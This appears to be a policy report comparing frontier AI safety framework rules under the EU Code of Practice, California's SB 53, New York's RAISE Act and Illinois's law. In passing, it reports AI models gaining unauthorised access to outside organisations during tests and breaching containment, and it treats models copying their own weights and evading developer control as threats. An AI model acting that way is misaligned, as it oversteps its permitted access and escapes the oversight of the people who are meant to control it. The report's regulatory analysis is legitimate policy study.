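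AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* counts the required list of risks among the Code's main advances on existing practice. The list adds little on weapons and cyberattacks, which most frameworks already covered. It adds more on manipulation, since only two of the twelve frameworks METR compared in December 2025, Google DeepMind's and Nvidia's, included it. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework three months before the Code came out.

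### Tiers, and who decides where they lie

For each of the four risks, a company must define measurable tiers based on what its models can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. The framework must describe the safeguards needed at each tier and estimate when the company will pass the highest tier that any of its models has reached. Neither the White House list nor the Seoul text called for such forecasts.

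The Code requires a company to define a tier that its models have not yet reached, so that it does not run out of thresholds as the models improve. Astra, for example, crossed the higher of OpenAI's two cybersecurity thresholds. Under the Code, a company in that position has to define a further tier, to decide in advance what to do about the next model.

The Code lets each company decide where its tiers lie. One company could place its first biological tier at a model that helps a science graduate make a known weapon, and another could place it at a model that helps a complete beginner do so. Each must explain to the AI Office why its choice keeps the risk acceptable, and must leave a safety margin in case its tests understate the model's abilities or users get around its safeguards. But the Code sets no maximum probability of a catastrophe, or any other limit that applies to all companies.

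The Code limits how far a company can fall behind its competitors. A framework must be "at least state-of-the-art", and so must the model evaluations. The Code's glossary defines best practice as what the companies it covers accept as the best methods at the time, and the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology beyond that. The industry and the researchers around it therefore do much to set the standard. If researchers find a better way to bring out a model's hidden abilities, for example, a company that keeps using last year's method may no longer meet the Code.

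### Outside evaluators

The Code requires independent outside evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, to evaluate a model for systemic risks. The outside evaluators must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through management. They should get enough access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough time, which the Code suggests means at least 20 business days in most cases. OpenAI's 2025 framework let the company decide whether a release needed such outside tests.

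A company needs no outsiders in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, or than one released before the Code. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. The second is when the company searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still finds nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

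After release, the company must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. The company may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it may normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. None of the twelve company frameworks promised outsiders this freedom to publish, so it is one of the Code's clearest additions to them.

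### The minimum security goal

Each company must set a security goal that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. These must include at least insiders and "non-state external threats". The Code defines the latter as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with substantial attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. Insiders include AI models, which might copy their own weights out of the company.

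An appendix lists measures such as encrypting model weights, checking at least every six months who has access to them, and running background checks on staff. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

This is a firmer minimum than the "appropriately secure environment" of the White House text, but it is not very demanding for a leading developer. The Code's minimum leaves out attacks by states unless the company expects them, while Anthropic's level 3 standard of 2023 already took them into account. The Code also exempts a model from all the security requirements if it is less capable than one whose weights anybody can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

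### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

A company must give the AI Office its full, unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. Before releasing a model, it must write a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and describes the tests, the safeguards and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation so that the Office can interpret the results itself. The company must generally update the report every six months for its most capable models.

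The deadline for an initial incident report depends on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The public is entitled to much less. A company must publish a summary of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and may remove sensitive commercial information. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe or safer. The Code does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so presumably the company decides first. The Code is weaker on publication than both the Seoul commitments and California's law.

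Confidential reporting lets a company describe security weaknesses and dangerous test results in detail without helping attackers or competitors. Under Article 55, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the AI Office must protect trade secrets and other information it obtains this way. But outside groups such as METR and SaferAI cannot judge the quality of the full framework from a summary.

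### Three clauses beside earlier company wording

Companies' existing practices were well documented by the time the Code appeared. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares excerpts from companies' public documents with the safety measures in the Code's third draft. The table similarly compares three clauses of the final text with wording that companies had published earlier.

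| Clause | Code of Practice, July 2025 | Earlier company wording |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Tiers "are measurable", and the model has not reached at least one of them | Anthropic, 2023: a promise to define level 4 before training a level 3 model. Microsoft, February 2025: "qualitative capability thresholds" |
| Weapons | "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" | Microsoft, February 2025: "significantly lowers the barriers to a low-skilled actor" |
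| Halting | Companies "will only proceed" if they find the risks acceptable | OpenAI, April 2025: no release at High "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized" |

The requirement to define a tier that has not yet been reached closely resembles a promise Anthropic made two years earlier. For Anthropic, the Code mostly confirmed an existing idea, but Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had no capability thresholds and would have to write some if they signed and had a covered model. The requirement that tiers be "measurable" matches company practice less closely. Microsoft had defended qualitative thresholds for their "important flexibility", according to excerpts collected by METR. The requirement had a public precursor in the British government's 2023 paper, which argued for thresholds on which informed observers would agree. It may still change little, because the Code does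 not define "measurable", and Microsoft could argue that experts can measure a model against a carefully worded description.

The Code's clause on weapons looks almost like a copy of Microsoft's, but Microsoft uses the wording for its critical risk level, while the Code uses it for a risk that every signatory must assess. The drafters based their list on the Act and on "international approaches", so the two texts may share a source. The Code's list is broader than those of several companies. OpenAI and Meta covered chemical and biological weapons but not radiological or nuclear ones, and G42 covered only biological threats.

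The Code's rules on halting go further than OpenAI's framework in two ways. They apply to developing and using a model as well as releasing it, whereas, apart from security controls, OpenAI required safeguards against the dangers of development itself only at the Critical level. They also contain no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful, while OpenAI's framework does. OpenAI could try to keep that exception by including it in its criteria for acceptable risk, since the Code lets companies write their own. It would then have to justify the choice to the AI Office, which it did not have to do when the framework was purely voluntary.

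The similarities don't show who influenced whom, because Microsoft and OpenAI published their versions while the drafting was under way, and both companies could read and comment on the drafts.

### Powers and fines

The Commission could not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models during their first year. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes that year as time for companies to work with the AI Office on meeting the standards. Enforcement starts only in 2027 for models already on the market in August 2025, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

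Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to take corrective measures, and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission may also interview company staff.

Providers of general-purpose AI models can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists grounds including breaking the Act's rules, supplying misleading information, refusing access to a model and ignoring an order to take measures. A company can be fined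 only if it acted intentionally or negligently.

Breaking the Code is not one of the listed grounds for a fine. A signatory that ignores its own framework loses its simplest way of showing that it complies with the Act, but the Commission would presumably have to establish a breach of the Act itself before it could fine the company. California can fine a company directly for failing to follow its own framework.

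The Office has few people for this work. The chairs had recommended 100 staff for its AI safety unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people in late July, and Fortune reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Office can also use a panel of 60 independent scientists and a confidential reporting tool for whistleblowers. The chairs had asked for such a channel.

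### The first enforcement actions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the questions about safety went only to certain developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored use after release. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

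In July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. At a press briefing on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told the companies to "get their house in order". According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), he also raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases, and the Commission had not previously raised this possibility publicly over specific incidents.

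In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirmed the requests in November. The Office had asked about every case in which a model breached containment, whether any of them affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. By early December the Commission had not announced a fine or a recall.

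Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If an unreleased model escapes during a test, a company could say that the Act did not yet apply. But Article 55 covers risks that stem from developing a model, and signatories to the Code assess risks and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including before release. The Code cannot extend the Act, so a court may have to decide. The outcome matters for frameworks because many of their measures, such as tests during training and limits on internal use, apply before a model goes on the market.

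The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the Act, to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content showing people who have not consented. The consolidated text, summarised in the European Commission's *Article 101*, keeps the same maximum fines for model providers.

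### How much the EU decided

The EU had more influence over which risks safety frameworks cover than the governments at Seoul did. Independent experts wrote the four risks into the Code, but the Commission appointed the experts and published their text as a way to comply with a binding law. A signatory can add risks to the list but cannot remove any of the four.

The Code sets minimum conditions for security, outside testing and reporting, but companies decide how dangerous a model must be before each tier applies and how much risk to accept. On the central question of when a model is too dangerous to release, the Code is therefore closer to Canada's fish-processing plans than to a national limit on coal dust, except that Canadian regulators approve the plans first.

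A company can revise its framework without permission, but it must record what it changed and why, send the new version to the AI Office, and assess at least once a year whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. The framework cannot fall below the state of the art, as it could under a voluntary policy. The Commission can influence what the Code means without rewriting it, because signatories agree to interpret it in line with the AI Office's guidance. In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which analyses how companies should divide responsibility for risk among managers, boards and auditors, and includes a detailed checklist. The AI Office has also held a workshop on what makes an outside evaluator qualified and independent, according to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent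 external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Neither document changes the tiers, but work of this kind could gradually turn broad phrases such as "adequately qualified" into firmer requirements.

No authority has to approve a framework before a company uses it. A signatory must finish its framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and then has five business days to send it in, so the Office may have only about a week to read it before release. The Office may not see the full model report until three weeks after release, if it has received an interim report and accepts that the company is acting in good faith. If it objected then, it would be asking the company to change or withdraw a product already in use. The Commission has the legal power to do this, but it was not yet clear from the first investigations whether it would use that power to reject a company's thresholds.

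## California's duty to publish and follow a framework

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect three months later. Its framework duties apply to "large frontier developers", the law's term for companies above both its compute and revenue thresholds. When the bill passed, the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, counted five companies that the law would cover: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

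### The ten topics

Section 22757.12(a), as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists what a framework must contain. A company must describe how it approaches:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practices into its framework;
2. setting thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing whether a model has reached them;
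3. applying safeguards based on the results;
4. reviewing the results and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house;
5. using outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new public report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
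9. governing itself so that all of this happens;
10. managing risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

The framework needs to cover only catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, a model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. Manipulation, one of the four risks in the EU's Code, is not on the list. The definition also seems to exclude a cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help.

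Most of the ten topics had already appeared in the Seoul commitments and company frameworks, but the list leaves out the Seoul promise to halt work on a model that is too dangerous. Under the fourth topic, a company only has to describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. It could apparently satisfy this requirement by writing that its executives will read the test results and use their judgement.

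The legislature knew how much discretion the bill left to companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its analysis of the nearly final text, that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The committee read the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The word "whether" gives companies about as much discretion as "if at all" did in the Seoul text. A company might be able to cover the fifth topic by explaining that it doesn't use outside evaluators.

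### Writing, publishing, implementing and complying

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. These are four separate duties, so a company can meet some and fail others.

The duty to write a framework requires the document to cover certain topics. A company with excellent security would still breach this duty if its framework didn't mention how the company protects model weights.

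California requires a company to publish the framework itself, whereas the EU's Code may require signatories to publish only a summary. But the company may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The San Francisco Public Press points out that the law gives state officials no authority to review the redacted passages. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, receives the whole document.

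The law does not define "implement" or "comply with", and the two overlap. Suppose a framework promises that a safety committee will review every release. A company that never sets up the committee has not implemented its framework, while one that sets it up but releases a model without consulting it has implemented the framework but failed to comply with it. The penalty clause mentions only failure to comply, so the state's Attorney General would probably have to treat the missing committee as a failure to comply too in order to seek a penalty.

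### Revisions, reports and false statements

A company must review its framework at least once a year and can change it at any time without permission. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't require a waiting period before the new version applies, so a company could loosen a safeguard and release a model before the public learns of the change. The law also doesn't specify what makes a justification good enough.

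When a company releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. Developers below the revenue threshold need to include only basic information, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps they took to follow the framework. They can include this information in the system card, a document that leading developers already publish with new models.

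Large frontier developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. The office's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal for submitting these summaries. They are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the company chooses, and the public has no right to see them. The duty covers only assessments that a company makes, so a company that makes few will have little to send. The office also receives reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

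The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. For large frontier developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A large developer that skips a test promised in its framework therefore risks a second violation if it claims to have run the test.

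Outsiders often won't be able to tell whether a company skipped a test, but its employees may know. The law protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General that their employer has violated the law, including by not following its own framework. It does not protect contractors, and the Assembly committee noted that this leaves out external auditors and red-teamers.

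### What the penalties are for

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. A large frontier developer may have to pay up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident or fails to follow its own framework. The law has no rule for counting violations, so a company that sells access to a model for 30 days without a promised safeguard might have committed one violation or 30. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that makes a false statement faces no fine under it.

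SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is for breaking the law's requirements, not for causing deaths, although the San Francisco Public Press divided it by 50 deaths to get $20,000 per life. A developer whose model contributed to a disaster would owe nothing under SB 53 if it had followed its framework, published accurate documents and reported the incident on time. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, summed up this part of it as "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Victims might still be able to sue under other laws.

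### An example with two companies

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, train equally capable models. In tests, without a model, 10% of biology graduates can plan how to produce a known pathogen. With either model, 30% can. Neither model helps complete beginners much.

Alder's framework sets its biological threshold at doubling the graduates' success rate. Alder's model has tripled that rate, so under the framework Alder can't release it until outside experts have spent 100 hours trying, and failing, to get past the safeguards. Birch's threshold is a 50% success rate among beginners using the model. Birch's model is far below that, so Birch releases it the next day with ordinary refusals. Both companies are acting lawfully, provided they have published frameworks covering all ten topics and described their tests truthfully.

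Now suppose Alder worries about losing customers to Birch and releases its model after 40 hours of outside testing, during which nobody got past the safeguards. Alder breaks the law by releasing the model then, because it promised 100 hours. Birch has not broken the law, even though its model had no outside testing. If Alder claims in its transparency report that the experts spent 100 hours, it breaks the law again.

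Alder could have avoided this by changing 100 hours to 40 in its framework before the release and publishing the new version, with a reason for the change, within 30 days. It could even have adopted Birch's threshold.

The Attorney General might also try to challenge Birch's framework. The second topic is thresholds for identifying abilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", and Birch's threshold is arguably too high to identify them. But the law requires Birch only to describe its approach, and Birch could cite the Assembly committee's statement that the bill sets no standards.

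Because the law penalises only broken promises, a cautious lawyer would probably advise both companies to promise less. Coglianese and Lazer described a similar incentive for firms to leave expensive measures out of their plans. Publication gives the companies a reason to promise more, since customers, journalists and employees can compare Alder's framework with Birch's.

### The governor's working group

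In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by Wiener that would have required outside audits and banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The governor then asked three experts to advise on regulating AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

The working group published its final recommendations on 17 June 2025 in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report endorsed no particular bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The state should draw on companies' knowledge because they understand their models best, but outsiders should be able to check their claims. The evidence that companies disclosed too little came mainly from a 2024 index, in which 14 developers scored an average of 47% for openness about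 risks and 31% for openness about how they reduced them.

The working group came close to proposing SB 53's central duty. It wanted policy to ensure that developers "create and follow through on stated safety practices", and gave companies' published frameworks as an example. It also recommended whistleblower protections, an incident reporting system, and legal thresholds that the state could update.

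In two respects, the group wanted more than the legislature eventually required. First, it called for disclosure "informed by clear standards developed by policymakers". It used California's building code, which limits the height of a stair to 7.5 inches, to argue that detailed rules need not stop an industry from growing. Second, it thought that transparency was often not enough without independent checks.

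### The amendments of July 2025

SB 53 began in January 2025 as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers. In early July, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, added the duties to publish safety documents and report incidents. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credits the working group, links to the Seoul commitments and says the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments".

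The early July version required companies to describe their testing and safeguards "in specific detail", but did not mention capability thresholds, which became the second of the ten topics. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had them added on 16 July, drawing on company practice. Its analysis from that day quoted two company documents that it had found quoted in the working group's report. In one, Google reported that a model had reached an early-warning level for cyberattacks. In the other, OpenAI warned that its models were close to the company's high-risk threshold for biology. The committee concluded that thresholds were "ubiquitous" among developers and would let outside experts check companies' results.

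Other amendments that day depended less on the companies. Wiener agreed to yearly outside audits from 2030, which would have checked whether a company followed its framework and whether the framework was clear enough to judge compliance. Companies would also have had to tell the Attorney General when a model first reached one of their thresholds, much as the British government had suggested in 2023. Under that rule, OpenAI would probably have had to notify California when Astra reached the company's Critical threshold. The committee also limited the bill to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue, a figure it took from a proposal Anthropic had published nine days earlier.

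### The late amendments

Wiener was negotiating with the bill's opponents in the technology industry by late August, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025). The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which deliberates in secret, passed a weaker version on 29 August, and further changes followed on 5 September. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that lawmakers first removed the audit requirement and then the phrase "in specific detail".

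| Subject | After the July amendments | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| How companies describe their procedures | "In specific detail" | How they approach each topic |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million |
| Updating who is covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries |
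| A model first reaches a company's threshold | Report to the Attorney General | No separate report |
| Theft of model weights | Report every case | Report only if it leads to death or injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The Assembly committee wrote in September that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". That is good evidence that lobbying affected the text, but it doesn't show which company or group obtained which change. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics had taken part in the discussions. He added that Anthropic gave technical assistance and that Wiener held talks with TechNet, an industry association. Wiener's office said it was "unable to answer" when the newspaper asked who had made individual edits.

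The San Francisco Public Press later reported that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm they might suffer if too many people qualified as whistleblowers, according to Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored the bill. The final version removed whistleblower protection for contractors and most employees. The legislature released letters to its committees but withheld any direct correspondence with Wiener.

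The late amendments reduced what a company had to disclose and the maximum penalty for a violation, but they also made the bill stricter in some ways. The early July version required companies to "write, implement" and publish their safety documents. Legislators later added "comply with", which made the duty to follow the documents more explicit. They also added internal governance to the list of topics the documents had to cover, and dropped a 30-day grace period that the July amendments had allowed for the least serious violations.

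### What the companies wanted

Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the last major amendments. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Anthropic wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and that without them competition might push companies to cut back on safety work. It also asked for more detail about tests and for regulators to be able to update the rules, both of which the amendments had just weakened.

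OpenAI did not endorse the bill. In a letter to Newsom, it argued that a company that follows federal or international frameworks should count as complying with state rules. The final law allows this only for incident reports, and only if the Office of Emergency Services finds that a federal rule is at least as strict. Google took no public position. Meta set up a political fund to resist AI regulation.

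Industry associations were more openly opposed. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators changed it further. In a joint letter, these three said a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They also asked for 60 days to correct violations but did not get them.

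They also argued that the revenue threshold would exempt small companies with dangerous models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. The working group had made the same point. But one of the changes made to satisfy the opposition raised the threshold to $500 million, which exempted more companies.

Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that opponents were complaining mostly in Wiener's office rather than in public, so the published letters may not show everything companies asked for. The Assembly passed the bill by 57 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8.

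### How much California decided

The legislature took most of the ten topics from existing practice. It declared in the law's findings that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", although not all developers reported consistently. In a letter reproduced in the Senate Rules Committee's analysis, the sponsors called the requirements of an earlier, stricter version "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Supporters had a reason to make the bill sound mild, since they needed votes and the governor's signature, but the content of the ten topics supports their claim. The law would require the most from a company such as Nvidia, whose framework had no capability thresholds in December 2025, if it trained a model above the compute threshold.

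California defines what counts as a catastrophe, but each company decides how dangerous a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards, what those safeguards are, and whether to release the model anyway.

Companies can also change their frameworks whenever they like, as long as they publish and explain each change. No state agency can add a topic or tighten a threshold. Starting in January 2027, the Department of Technology will advise the legislature each year on whether to change which models and companies the law covers. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General make such changes directly.

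A company doesn't need approval for its framework, and the law doesn't let the state block a model's release. The Attorney General can sue a company that omits a required topic or breaks its own rules, but has little basis for challenging a threshold as too weak. The federal rules on oil-spill plans that Ayres and Braithwaite described are similar, except that they require an engineer's certificate.

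## New York, Illinois and the federal proposals of 2026

New York's legislature passed a bill on 12 June 2025, more than three months before California enacted SB 53. The bill would have let the state challenge a release as too dangerous even if the company's own framework allowed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to replace most of its text with that of California's law. Illinois also copied California's law in July 2026 but added a yearly outside audit.

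### The RAISE Act as New York passed it

State senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The version that passed (New York State Senate, 2025) required large developers to implement and publish a "safety and security protocol" describing "reasonable protections and procedures" that would, if they worked, appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from a model that committed a crime without meaningful human intervention.

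Regardless of what it wrote, the company also had to have appropriate safeguards against an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and could not release a model that would create such a risk. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation and to impose a penalty of up to $10 million for the first violation and up to $30 million for any later one.

These duties would have mattered most for a company like Birch, the hypothetical developer that set its biological threshold so high that its model needed no outside testing. California's law lets Birch release the model. Under the 2025 bill, New York's attorney general could have disregarded Birch's threshold and argued that a model that triples biology graduates' success at planning a pathogen is unreasonably dangerous, and a judge would have decided. California's vetoed SB 1047 contained a similar ban.

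The bill did not define "unreasonable". The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that this gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion". The courts would have had final say over the word's meaning, but they had no earlier cases about frontier models to draw on. A company facing a $10 million penalty would also have had good reason to accept the attorney general's view.

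### The governor's rewrite

New York's governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it afterwards. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Hochul opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53 and at first treated it as her best offer. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her complaint that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". That was a fair criticism of the word "unreasonable". A more exact standard would have answered it, but Hochul's text had no standard for releases.

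Technology companies also wanted the bill changed. The New York lawyers Berman and Oberfield write that companies and others "aggressively asserted their views", leading the governor to temper it. Gounardes accused technology and venture capital firms of trying to "literally write their own AI safety laws". Neither account shows which company obtained which change. But Californian legislators had already softened SB 53 to satisfy its opponents, so New York adopted those concessions along with the text.

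Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026. The table compares both versions with the Californian law and the later Illinois law.

| | New York, passed June 2025 | New York, amended March 2026 | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with framework duties | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as amended New York | Same as amended New York |
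| Framework | Must describe "reasonable protections" | "In detail", how the company "handles" ten topics | How the company "approaches" ten topics | Same as California, from 2028 |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No | No |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | No | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | $10 million, $30 million | $1 million, $3 million | $1 million, $1 million | $1 million, $3 million |

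The change from computing costs to revenue leaves out some developers with dangerous models. A start-up that spends $300 million on computing to train a frontier model and earns $50 million a year would have been a large developer under the 2025 bill, but it doesn't need a framework under the amended law. City & State notes that the original test would also have covered Chinese developers with relatively low revenue.

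Legislators also dropped a duty to keep records of safety tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. They removed the attorney general's right to read a company's protocol on request with only the redactions required by federal law.

### What stayed stricter in New York

Some people involved in the negotiations tried to extend the deadline for incident reports to 15 days, as in California, but legislators kept it at 72 hours. The 72 hours start once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has happened. But New York adopted California's narrower definition of an incident. The 2025 bill would have required a company to report the theft of a model's weights if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires a report of a theft only if somebody dies or is injured.

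Legislators also got stronger wording on frameworks. New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of the ten topics, while California dropped a similar phrase. A vague promise that executives will use their judgement might satisfy California's law, but New York's attorney general could argue that it is not a detailed description. The difference is smaller for thresholds, because Birch would have to explain its biological threshold more fully but would not have to lower it.

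The biggest addition may turn out to be a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office can write rules to implement the law, and can consider requiring companies to report or publish more, for example by sending it their frameworks. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has been a leading regulator of cybersecurity for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI. The office could probably use its rules to specify how much detail is enough. It would have a weaker legal basis for setting a maximum level of risk, because the law describes its extra powers in terms of reporting and publication.

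Large developers must also file a statement with the office every two years, and pay a share of its costs, before they may develop or operate a frontier model in New York. This resembles a licence, but the contents the law lists for the statement are names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the law gives the office no express power to reject a company on safety grounds. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or about $365,000 a year, which is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

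New York's amended RAISE Act is weaker than California's law in one respect, because it has no section on whistleblower protection. *The new frontier*, by Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, lists this among the differences that remain between the two laws.

New York's legislature adopted California's list of topics and repeated California's finding that frameworks were already industry practice. Companies set the standard for their own models. They can change their frameworks as freely as in California, although the new office can change what they have to disclose. No official approves a framework in advance. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework or fails to publish a "compliant" one, and because the law requires detail, it is easier to argue that a vague framework doesn't comply. The law therefore affects how much companies explain, but it mostly accepts the levels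 of danger they choose.

### The Illinois audit, step by step

In May 2026 SB 315 passed the Illinois House unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). At the signing on 6 July, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president should have passed similar legislation but had been unwilling, the Daily Herald reported. Most of the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats SB 53, including the ten topics and the loose verb "approaches". The main addition is the audit requirement. Advocates had also sought one in California and New York, but it did not survive in either state, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

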